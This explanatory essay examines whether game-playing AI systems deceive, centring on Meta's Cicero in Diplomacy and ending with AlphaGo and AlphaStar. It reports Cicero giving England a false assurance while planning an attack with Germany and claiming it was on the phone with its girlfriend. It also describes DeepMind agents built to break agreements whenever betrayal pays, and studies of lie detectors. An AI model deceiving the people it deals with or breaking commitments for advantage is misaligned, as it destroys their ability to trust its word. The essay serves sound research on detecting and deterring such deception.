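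Even a perfect score would show only that Cicero's messages matched its plan when it sent them. To find out how often it kept its promises, researchers have to compare the messages with the final orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues later did this for both Cicero and human players. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) illustrates their method with Germany's promise to support England's invasion of Sweden.

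### How an honest message became a broken promise

The planner chose orders only for the current turn. To save time, the developers used a model that imitated human players to predict later turns. A promise to leave a region empty for several years was therefore based partly on a guess about what a person would do. On the next turn, the planner started again and could choose different orders.

Cicero could also change its plan within a turn without telling anyone. The program that decided when to write to each player did not take Cicero's plan into account. The developers added a rule that prompted a message when Cicero's initial plan involved supporting another player or attacking a common enemy with them. They describe no similar rule for telling a player that Cicero had dropped an agreement.

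The speed of the league was another source of inconsistency. A message took 10 to 30 seconds to write, so Brown and colleagues used a separate machine for each conversation and another to update the orders. The machine writing to England did not restart when Germany sent a message, so its messages could be slightly out of date, and two machines may sometimes have been using different plans.

Cicero also had little reason to protect its reputation. The model that estimated its future score used the board and recent orders but not the conversations. Bakhtin and colleagues say Cicero did not consider how its messages might affect relationships over the course of a game. Human experts do consider this. In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, the developers' account, MetaAI_Official, said the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys the trust they have built.

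### The disputed games

Park and colleagues searched the published transcripts and found several exchanges that they describe as deception. Each has three possible explanations. Cicero may have sent an honest message and then changed its plan. The language model may have imitated what people write, without the message reflecting any plan. Or Cicero may have planned the deceit, sending a false message because the recipient's mistake would help a plan it already had.

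#### The North Sea

The strongest evidence of planned deceit comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, and then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England thought it had France's support.

Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it had already planned the betrayal with Germany when it made its promise to England. This rules out a single change of plan but not two. Cicero could have switched to helping England during their conversation and then switched back. That would be hard to believe of a person, but it is more plausible for a program that kept replanning and could abandon a promise for a gain of about one percentage point. An even simpler possibility is that the machine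 writing to England was using a different plan from the separate machine writing to Germany.

Even if Cicero's promise to England was honest, the language model could have written the later remark about England's mistake, which sounds like an admission, by imitating human players. The model had learned from human games in which players conspire, and it received all of Cicero's conversations as input, including the promise to England.

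Planned deceit would require the promise to be part of the plan to attack, but Cicero's planner compared orders, not combinations of orders and lies. A useful lie could still have passed the filters. The language model could have written a false promise by mistake, the contradiction filter could have missed it, and the strategic filter could have kept it because England would then leave the North Sea open. Cicero would then have sent the lie partly because of its effect on England, without having set out to lie.

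The transcript shows that Cicero gave England a false assurance, but not which of these things happened. To find out, researchers would need the plan each machine was using when it wrote each message.

#### The demilitarised zone

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany an attack on England. Replanning explains this well, because a demilitarised zone is normally meant to last for several turns and Cicero planned only one turn ahead. Nothing in Park and colleagues' description suggests that Cicero was already planning the attack when it agreed to the zone.

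Imitation may also have contributed. Players often offer demilitarised zones, and one of the sample messages that Diplomacy experts wrote to improve Cicero's opening messages contained such an offer. The language model could easily have written such an agreement as a standard friendly phrase.

Park and colleagues note that Cicero won this game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, and they attribute the win partly to repeated deception. But one game isn't enough to tell how much the broken promises helped. The North Sea exchange comes from the same game, so the two cases are not independent evidence of a general habit.

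#### Austria's attack on Russia

In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

Replanning could also explain the attack. Cicero predicted other players' moves partly from what would benefit them, so it could come to expect a betrayal even from a player who had promised peace. Its reply describes this reasoning, but the reply is weak evidence of why it attacked, because the language model received the planned orders, not the calculations behind them. Brown and colleagues found that the model had little ability to explain the reasons for a complex set of actions, and they trained one of the nonsense classifiers to catch bad justifications. Human players often say they attacked because they expected to be attacked,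 and the language model may have been repeating that excuse.

There is no sign of planned deceit here either. To conclude that Cicero planned to deceive Russia, we would need evidence that it made the agreement in order to attack later, and its planner did not work out strategies of that kind over several turns.

#### The girlfriend

Cicero once went offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

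Imitation is by far the most likely explanation for the answer. Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because players in the training games often discussed theirs. The list of blocked words and phrases was meant to reduce this problem, but this answer got past it. Replanning can't explain the answer, which had nothing to do with orders. The planner couldn't have requested an excuse either, because an intent contained only military orders.

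The answer was still false, and the player had no good way of knowing. The website told users only that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents. Brown and colleagues say they didn't tell Cicero's opponents that they were facing an AI because they wanted to see whether it could pass as human and expected people to treat a known program differently. In an earlier experiment without conversation, some players had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it.

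No message during the league games indicated that a player thought Cicero was a program, although one player mentioned a suspicion after a game. After revealing Cicero's identity, the developers asked participants for consent to publish their conversations. The players' false belief that Cicero was human therefore came partly from the study's design, and the girlfriend message reinforced a belief they already held.

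### Was the claim of honesty true?

Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, wrote that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" because all its messages matched actions it was currently planning, but that it sometimes changed its plans. Andrew Goff, also on the team, said in the Reddit session that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, and that the team could see that it meant its messages when it sent them. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* went further, reporting that Cicero's creators had intentionally removed its ability to lie.

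Lewis's statement that all messages matched Cicero's current plan is too strong, because the developers' own paper says that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Goff's claim is more defensible because it allows for accidents, but he gave no figures, and he made it before Park and colleagues published the North Sea exchange.

Park and colleagues reject the defence. They hold that an honest commitment must be sincere when it is made and must then be kept. Their examples show that Cicero failed to keep commitments. But requiring every commitment to be kept is too strict a test of honesty, because a player who tells an ally in good time that a deal is off has broken a promise without deceiving anyone.

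The developers' rule was too loose. It required a message to match Cicero's plan when it was sent, but did not require Cicero to keep to the plan or warn anyone when it changed. When a person says "I'll support you", we normally take them to have decided to do it, at least until something important changes. Cicero's plan might last only until the next message. A program could follow such a rule perfectly and still leave its allies with false beliefs at the end of every turn.

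Cicero's behavior fits the description of specification gaming, because it satisfied the letter of the honesty rule while defeating its purpose, but training did not teach Cicero to exploit the rule. The reinforcement learning included no conversations, since simulating them would have taken too much computation, so Cicero was never rewarded for a successful lie. The language model learned only to imitate human messages. Self-play helped Cicero predict when an attack would benefit it, and a separate system wrote friendly messages. Park and colleagues' claim that Cicero learned to deceive is therefore somewhat misleading.

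Cicero's two parts still served one objective. Noam Brown, answering from the MetaAI_Official account, said that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score, with a penalty for departing from human-like play. The developers could have made Cicero give promises more weight, plan further ahead or announce changes of plan. Each change would probably have made its word more reliable. But an opponent could exploit a program that kept bad bargains, and a warning before an attack would give the victim time to defend.

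## Did Cicero deceive more than people do, and did it pay?

Wongkamjan and colleagues studied 24 games and found that, by their measure, Cicero broke fewer promises per message than people did. Yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. The study also found little sign that Cicero's messages helped it win.

### How the study worked

The games had 69 human players, counting returning players once for each game. The researchers recruited them from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 per game, which took about three hours. Copies of Cicero played the other powers. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these players knew from the start that they were facing a program, and they guessed which powers it controlled.

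Before negotiating each turn, the human players entered their planned moves. For Cicero, the researchers logged its intents. The human players also labelled every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. The games produced 27,665 messages, 20,270 of them from Cicero.

Cicero could not label its own messages as lies, so the researchers needed a measure that worked for both Cicero and human players. They trained a parser to translate English messages into a structured notation that lists the moves a player has agreed to make. A message counted as a broken commitment if any of those moves was missing from the player's final orders that turn. For example, Germany might agree to move to Sweden and then attack Norway instead.

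| Sender and recipient | Messages | Detected broken commitments | Sender marked as lies | Recipient judged to be lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | – | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | – |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) | – | – |

### What the counts depend on

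Per message, people broke commitments to Cicero 61% more often than Cicero broke commitments to them. Much of this gap exists because Cicero sent more messages. The first two rows cover the same pairings of a person with a copy of Cicero, in the same games, and in those pairings people broke 63 detected commitments while Cicero broke 53, a difference of only 19%. The rate per message is more useful for deciding whether to believe a particular message, while the count per pairing is a better guide to how many betrayals to expect in a game.

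The denominator matters even more for deliberate lies. As the table shows, 5.3% of people's messages to Cicero were lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people, a ratio of about 2.7. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% and 0.6%, a ratio of about six, because they divide both counts by all 7,395 messages that people sent. This exaggerates the difference, since people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to other people.

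Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero than to each other because they believed it did not hold grudges. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier set of twelve games without programs, in which players marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%. People lied to Cicero at about this normal rate, but the rate between people in the games with Cicero was only 2.0%. Another possible explanation, then, is that two or three people surrounded by copies of a strong program had more reason to stick together.

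People also did not break more detected commitments to Cicero than to each other, although they reported lying to it more. The two measures overlap surprisingly little. In a sample of 1,611 messages from people, an expert identified 16 as deceptive, and the senders had marked only three of those as lies. In some of the others, the sender apparently made an honest promise and then changed plans, as Cicero sometimes did. For example, a player controlling France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy.

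### How reliable is the detector?

To test the detector, experts checked 4,792 messages. The detector had flagged 39 of them as broken commitments, and the experts confirmed 20, so its precision was 0.51. They also found eight broken commitments it had missed, so its recall was 20 out of 28, or 0.71. About half of the detections in the table are therefore likely to be false alarms.

Many false alarms came from the parser. In one case, Italy said it would retreat from Serbia to Budapest if another player forced it out. The parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia, and the detector counted a broken commitment when Italy didn't move there.

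If the detector makes mistakes at the same rate for every sender, the estimates can be corrected for them. The detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of messages that broke no commitment. Subtracting false alarms and adding back missed cases gives rates of about 0.5% for Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% for people's messages to Cicero and 1.6% for people's messages to each other. The correction lowers Cicero's rate relative to people's, because false alarms make up a larger share of a low rate. But it relies on only 28 confirmed cases, and the detector may make mistakes at a different rate for Cicero than for people.

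The detector also misses some kinds of deception. In one exchange, a person playing Italy falsely told Cicero, which was playing Turkey, that Italy was open to an alliance against Austria. The message mentioned no specific move, so the detector had nothing to compare with Italy's orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that people often lie about relationships this way, so the detector probably underestimates human deception.

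Another gap in the detector probably favours Cicero. The detector compares a promise only with the orders for the same turn. Cicero planned one turn at a time and could drop a longer agreement on the next turn. A player who lost territory that way would reasonably call it a broken promise, but it would not appear in the table.

These gaps make it hard to say exactly how much less deceptive Cicero was than people, but the results suggest that it didn't break its word far more often.

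### Why did people suspect Cicero more?

The players' suspicions are poor evidence of deception. Among the messages between people, recipients judged 162 to be lies and were right about five. Senders had marked 45 of all these messages as lies, so 162 messages picked at random would have included about three lies. In another sample, people suspected 289 of the 1,868 messages they received, and an expert agreed with them about only five.

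Players may have distrusted Cicero because they knew it was a program. Their average F-score for recognising it, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect identification, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, but only 17% said the same of the AI players.

Cicero's messages may also have sounded insincere. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that what Cicero said over the course of a game was "garbage" and did not reflect what it was doing. That judgement is harsher than the low rate of broken commitments supports, but the rate covers only promises about moves, and players also notice vague answers and friendly messages that don't lead to cooperation.

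### How the transcripts and the averages fit together

In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues write that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies". Their examples and the low average rate can both be accurate. In the 2024 games, each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages per game and broke 1.3 detected commitments, while each human player broke 1.4. A rate below 1% can therefore still mean a betrayal in most games. The rate also gives every message equal weight, so a broken promise that loses an ally several supply centres counts the same as one about a harmless move.

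The detector would also have missed much of what Park and colleagues found. Cicero's claim to have been on the phone with its girlfriend contained no orders, and its non-aggression agreement with Russia probably named no specific move. The demilitarised zone with England would have counted only if Cicero entered it on the same turn.

But anyone searching the thousands of messages in Meta's league was likely to find some striking examples of deception, and a similar search of the human players' messages would probably have found some too. Calling Cicero "an expert liar" implies that it was more deceptive than other players, but the available comparison suggests the opposite.

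### Did talk win Cicero's games?

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. To find out how much its messages contributed, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played every position. In each game, only three of the seven copies, chosen at random, could send messages. In 60 games those three wrote normal English, in another 60 only their messages about moves got through, and in the remaining 60 they sent random messages from old games.

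The researchers then estimated how many supply centres each kind of message was worth, after allowing for which power a copy played. Messages about moves did best, at 0.2 supply centres more than random messages, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect could be zero. Messages in full English did no better. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 supply centres.

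This is good evidence that talking to other copies of itself did not help Cicero much. It is weaker evidence about games against people, who may respond differently to messages. The interval also includes a gain of 0.9 supply centres, which is substantial when an average player has fewer than five. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed repeating the games against people with Cicero limited to messages about moves, which would be a more direct test.

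Their measurements of persuasion provide some evidence about people. A message counted as persuasive if it suggested a move that the recipient had not planned before the talks but then made. About 8% of messages from both people and Cicero contained such a suggestion, and the success rates were:

| Sender | Recipient | Suggestions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Human | 10.9% |
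| Human | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero was about half as persuasive to people as other people were. It still sent people so many messages that, at these rates, about 60 would have succeeded, or two or three per game. Some of those successes may have mattered. But most suggestions in Diplomacy are offers to cooperate, so even a successful one is not evidence that deception worked. A player may also have changed plans for a reason unrelated to the message.

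Diplodocus, another Meta program, shows that strong Diplomacy play does not require talk, because it plays a version of the game without messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who also worked on Cicero, recalls playing Austria against it. Diplodocus moved into one of his home supply centres early, which players usually treat as an act of war, and still finished in an extremely strong position.

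None of this directly measures whether Cicero's broken promises helped it win. That would require games against a version of Cicero with the same planning ability that always kept its word. Researchers at DeepMind ran an experiment of this kind with simpler agents.

### When does breaking a promise pay?

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with agents that had learned Diplomacy without messages, first by imitating people and then through reinforcement learning. They added two protocols for making formal agreements about the next turn. One let two players agree to peace, meaning that neither would attack the other's units or enter the other's supply centres. The other let them agree on every move each would make.

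The agents judged a possible agreement by simulating the next turn with and without it. Under the protocol that fixed every move, they looked for deals with a high Nash bargaining score, which is one player's gain over having no deal multiplied by the other's. A deal that gives each player 3 extra percentage points of winning chance scores 9, while one that gives them 5 and 1 scores 5. The score therefore favours balanced deals, which the other player is more likely to accept.

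Agents that always kept their agreements won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate. With the simpler peace agreements, they won up to 56% more often. Communication helped because each player could rely on the other to do what they had agreed.

The same reliability made them easy to exploit. Kramár and colleagues introduced agents that agreed to deals and then ignored them, and more sophisticated ones called Conditional Deviators. A Conditional Deviator chose its move as follows:

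1. It made an agreement in the same way as an honest agent.
2. It simulated the next turn on the assumption that its partner would keep the agreement.
3. It found its best move overall and its best move among those that the agreement allowed.
4. If the forbidden move had a higher expected value, even slightly, it broke the agreement.

Against partners that always kept their word, Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. Their partners kept making agreements with them after every betrayal, so breaking a promise did them no lasting harm.

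Cicero's planner could also abandon a promise for a small expected gain, but its human opponents could stop cooperating after a betrayal.

#### Adding punishment

Kramár and colleagues tested two responses to a broken agreement. In one, agents refused to make any further deals with the player who had broken it, which greatly reduced the advantage of Conditional Deviators and sometimes eliminated it.

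Sanctioning Agents went further and tried to make the offender lose. They normally chose the move that gave them the best chance of winning. After a betrayal, they subtracted the offender's chance of winning from their own and chose the move with the highest result. Suppose one move gives a betrayed Sanctioning Agent a 15% chance of winning and the offender 30%, while another gives them 14% and 20%. An ordinary agent would choose the first move, but the Sanctioning Agent scores the moves at −15 and −6 and chooses the second, which lowers its own chance by one percentage point and the offender's by ten.

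When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents. A deviator that broke agreements for small gains soon had several players working against it for the rest of the game.

The researchers then looked for the best time to betray a group of six Sanctioning Agents. Their Learned Deviator kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one was above a threshold and the danger of retaliation was below another. The danger was low if the partners were weak, or if one partner was so dominant that it would have opposed the deviator anyway. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds, with more than 40,000 games for each, and kept the most successful.

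The best version kept 99.8% of its agreements under the peace protocol and 99.7% under the other. When it did break one, it was on average around turn 82 of about 101 under the peace protocol and turn 93 of 110 under the other. Human experts also sometimes keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game. The agent's timing came from choosing the thresholds that won most often, and nobody had programmed it to wait.

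The Learned Deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement. This figure overstates how much betrayal helped, because the agent waited for favourable positions and might have won many of those games anyway. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent under the peace protocol and 1.0% more often under the other protocol. If every game has one winner, a 1.7% increase means winning 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%.

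#### Would punishment work outside the experiment?

Punishment made honesty nearly the best strategy, but the honest population was not completely stable. To punish others, Sanctioning Agents give up some of their own chances, and they give up more when many players break agreements. An agent that kept learning might therefore stop punishing, which would make betrayal advantageous again. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) suggest in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that repeated games against the same opponents, or a system that tracks reputations, may be needed to prevent this.

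The experiment also made broken promises unusually easy to identify, because the agreements were formal and lasted one turn, and everyone could see the moves afterwards. In ordinary Diplomacy, a player may promise friendship or misreport what a third player said, and some lies would remain hidden even after the orders were revealed. The people in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games were very bad at recognising lies they were told. Players who punished others on mistaken suspicions would also hurt honest partners.

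The results suggest that how much breaking a promise helped Cicero depended on how the victims responded. Copies of Cicero filled most of the seats in the 2024 games, and they had no long-term memory of grudges comparable to a Sanctioning Agent's. The few human players could retaliate. A strategy that worked in those games might do worse against six humans.

### Detecting a suspicious offer

If punishment comes too late to save a player's territory, a warning before the orders are final could help. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues built such a warning system from the part of Cicero that estimates how good a position is for each player.

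The system extracts the moves that a message proposes and calculates three numbers. Suppose Austria asks Italy for support in Serbia but might break the deal and take Trieste. In the formulas below, *I* and *A* are the moves Italy and Austria would otherwise make, *I\** and *A\** are the moves in Austria's proposal, and *u* is a player's expected future score.

- **Bait** is what Italy gains by accepting if Austria keeps its side: u_Italy(I\*, A\*) − u_Italy(I, A\*).
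- **Switch** is what Italy loses if it accepts and Austria breaks the deal: u_Italy(I\*, A\*) − u_Italy(I\*, A).
- **Edge** is what Austria gains if Italy accepts while Austria follows its own plan: u_Austria(I\*, A) − u_Austria(I, A).

A neural network then combines these numbers with the wording of the message. The researchers trained it on messages from the twelve games between people and tested it on 1,000 others, of which the senders had marked 80 as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, giving a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.24.

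Of the 61 lies the system missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could translate into moves. Correcting the translations by hand raised recall to only 0.30. Like the earlier detector, the system misses lies that don't mention a move, such as some lies about alliances.

By contrast, Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, flagged too many messages. The researchers gave it the board, the message and the moves that Cicero expected the sender to make, and asked whether the message was deceptive. It caught 55% of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages. Only 9.5% of the flagged messages were lies, barely more than the 8% expected from random guessing. Llama often treated any difference between the message and Cicero's predicted moves as deception, although a player may have several reasonable moves.

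The researchers also ran their system on Meta's collection of about 40,000 games, which had no labels for lies. It flagged 1.4% of the sampled messages, and reviewers who compared the promises with the final orders confirmed 73% of the warnings. The researchers could not estimate how many lies it missed. The results do not separate Cicero's messages from people's, so they do not show whether Cicero's offers were more deceptive.

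In the first test's single false alarm, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move and kept its word, even though it could have made a short-term gain by breaking the promise. Bait, switch and edge measure how tempting and damaging a betrayal would be, and a player can be strongly tempted without intending to betray anyone.

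## What did AlphaGo and AlphaStar find that nobody had taught them?

AlphaGo and AlphaStar both began by imitating human players and later made strong moves that surprised professionals. Neither program sent messages, so neither could deceive opponents by breaking promises. There is good evidence that AlphaGo went beyond its human examples, but only weak evidence for the more worrying claim that AlphaStar learned to mislead opponents with feints.

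### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. No program can check every continuation, so it has to choose which moves to consider and judge positions without playing every game to the end. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used a different kind of neural network for each task. A policy network learned from about 30 million positions in human games to estimate how likely a strong player was to choose each move. A value network learned from self-play to estimate who would win from a given position.

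AlphaGo combined the two in a tree search, which repeats the following steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each point until the search reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. Evaluate that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated finish to the game.
3. Use the result to update the average value of every move along the path.

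When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often. During the search, the score of a move *a* is

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P(a) is the probability the policy network gives the move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(a) is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant that AlphaGo's developers set to 5. The second term is a bonus for moves that people often play and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries the move more, so the move's results gradually come to matter more than its popularity.

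Suppose there are only two moves. The policy network gives the familiar one a probability of 0.9999 and the strange one 0.0001. The familiar move always evaluates to 0.10, a 55% chance of winning, and an untried move starts with a Q of 0.

| Simulations so far | Score of familiar move | Score of strange move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.595 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 58,300 | 0.1207 | 0.1207 |

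The search first tries the strange move after about 58,300 simulations. If the result is 0.30, a 65% chance of winning, the move's score jumps to 0.36 and the search keeps choosing it. By about 117,000 simulations, the search has tried the strange move more often than the familiar one, so AlphaGo would play it. But if the first result is a misleading −0.20, the search does not try the move again until about 1.5 million simulations.

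Silver and colleagues also used self-play to train a second policy network, which won most of its games against the one trained on human games. But the network trained on human games guided the search better. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play had concentrated the second network on a single best move.

### Move 37

In the second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, AlphaGo played the game's 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players often make this kind of move, called a shoulder hit, on the fourth line, but conventional wisdom held that playing it on the fifth let the opponent take too much territory along the edge. One of the English-language commentators, a top-ranked professional, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui,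 the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the previous year, said no human would play it and then called it beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, later looked up the policy network's estimate of the chance that a human would play move 37, which was about 1 in 10,000. Nobody had counted how often professionals play such moves, but the estimate shows that imitation alone would almost never have produced the move. AlphaGo played it because its search and the evaluations it had learned from self-play outweighed the human-trained network's low estimate.

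The stone later helped AlphaGo in the centre of the board, and Lee resigned after 211 moves. It is hard to say how much the stone contributed to the win, because AlphaGo also won three other games in the match.

### Move 78

In the fourth game, Lee unexpectedly wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre at move 78. AlphaGo replied badly and later resigned. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87. Professionals who analysed the game concluded that a correct reply would have defeated Lee's move.

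AlphaGo had also put the chance of a human playing move 78 at about 1 in 10,000. This probably mattered because the search uses the same rule to pick the opponent's replies. In the two-move example, the search first tries a reply that unlikely only after tens of thousands of simulations have reached the position before it, and positions several moves ahead get far fewer than that. AlphaGo could therefore find an unlikely move for itself at the current position and still overlook an unlikely reply a few moves later.

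### What people learned from the programs

Professionals studied AlphaGo's games and later trained with programs of similar strength. Shin, Kim and colleagues measured the effect in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate the player's chances of winning after each actual move and after the move the program rated best. A smaller gap between the two meant a better decision.

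Human players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also departed from earlier recorded games more often, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in training could explain part of the improvement. The measure also favours players who memorise a program's openings, whether or not they understand them. Even so, it is reasonable to use the program to judge players' moves because it plays better than any of them. The results suggest that people can also use many of the programs' discoveries.

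### What AlphaStar learned from people

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time until one has lost every building or gives up. Each player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, and a "fog of war" hides the rest.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why trial and error was not enough to learn the game. AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at each step and learned whether it had won only after thousands of steps. An agent that already fights well with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Training therefore pushes it back to ground units before it can learn whether aircraft would be better.

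DeepMind first trained AlphaStar on 971,000 replays of games by the top 22% of players. A network that only imitated these players ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then rewarded wins but penalised the agent for moving too far from human-like play. In some training games, the agent also earned a reward for following the opening of a particular human game.

The researchers measured how much human data helped in a simplified version of their training. An agent trained without any reached a rating of 149, well below the 418 of "Very Easy", the weakest of the game's built-in opponents that they tested. An agent trained only by imitation reached 936, and one trained by reinforcement learning with every use of human data reached 1,540. AlphaStar's unusual strategies were therefore variations on human play, and there is little reason to think it would have found them without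 human data.

### The league

Ordinary self-play has another weakness in StarCraft, where strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that learns to beat its latest version may forget how to beat an older one. DeepMind responded by training a league of agents with three different roles:

- **Main agents** tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past members of the league, and most of the rest against opponents they had forgotten how to beat.
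- **Main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the main agents.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

When choosing past opponents, a main agent favoured those it was less likely to beat. Its chance of selecting an opponent it beat with probability x was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive number. With p = 2, it selected an opponent it beat half the time 25 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time.

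Exploiters could win without being good all-round players, by using a trick that a prepared opponent would easily stop. This forced the main agents to learn how to stop it. DeepMind regularly reset the main exploiters to the imitation policy so that they would look for new tricks, and sometimes did the same with the league exploiters. In a simplified test, main agents reached a rating of 1,540 when trained without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters, and 1,824 with both kinds.

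The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents. This suggests the main agents had learned to deal with most of the tricks.

AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's European server against people who had agreed to take part. It ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players. The final version played 30 games with each race, and Scientific American reports that it won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players. Because opponents didn't know which account was AlphaStar, they couldn't study it and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

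### Unusual units and tactics

The best-documented surprises come from an earlier version of AlphaStar, which beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each in December 2018. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes how the agents' strategies changed over 14 days of training. Early agents favoured risky rushes with Photon Cannons (defensive buildings placed near the enemy's base) or Dark Templar (invisible fighters). Later agents built more workers than usual to strengthen their economy, or sacrificed two Oracles (flying units) to disrupt the opponent's workers.

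TLO said that AlphaStar turned well-known strategies on their head and used some he had not thought of, but MaNa was surprised by how human its style was. Another professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, called the final version's play "unimaginably unusual" when DeepMind published its results in October in a second post, *AlphaStar* (2019). None of the three players was an independent judge, since TLO co-authored the paper and the researchers thank the other two for their advice.

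Some people who watched the replays were less impressed. They saw a few solid plans for each race, carried out with excellent control, and little sign that AlphaStar adapted to its opponents' play. Both opinions can be right, since a plan can be new to professionals even if AlphaStar repeats it in most games.

### Speed and vision

In StarCraft, a program's better control of its army could make an ordinary strategy look brilliant, because the same army may lose under a person's control. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where anyone can place a stone where AlphaGo did.

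The December version of AlphaStar had the advantage of seeing every visible part of the map at once, while people have to move a camera around. It could also act very precisely in short bursts. DeepMind initially emphasised AlphaStar's average of about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later, DeepMind added that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's effective speed sometimes rose above that of both players. TLO was also playing Protoss, although he specialises in Zerg.

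DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or its view of the map. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) thought the critics were mostly right that superior speed and accuracy explained the wins, but he found the comparison harder than it looked.

DeepMind later trained a new agent that had to use a camera, and MaNa beat it. The agent had built a large army of Stalkers, a mobile ranged unit, and *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) credits MaNa's win to careful scouting and a powerful army of Immortals. But the agent had trained for only seven days, and MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar. Either fact could explain the loss as well as the camera requirement does.

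The final version of AlphaStar had to view the game through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Its average speed was slightly below that of human players with every race, and its peaks were much lower. In DeepMind's tests, raising the limit on actions made the agents weaker, possibly because they spent more of their training on controlling individual units and less on strategy. These results are fairly strong evidence that the final version did not depend on superhuman speed.

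The program could still select units anywhere on the map and target places outside the camera's view more accurately than people could. TLO thought that it made little use of these abilities and that its play felt fair. But Liu (2021), working from his own reproduction of the program, questioned in *Rethinking of AlphaStar* whether the matches were fair.

### Did AlphaStar learn to feint?

A feint is a visible move that draws the opponent's forces away from the real attack. Park and colleagues write in *AI Deception* that AlphaStar's game data show it had learned to feint, sending forces to an area it did not intend to attack. They add that such abilities helped it defeat 99.8% of active players.

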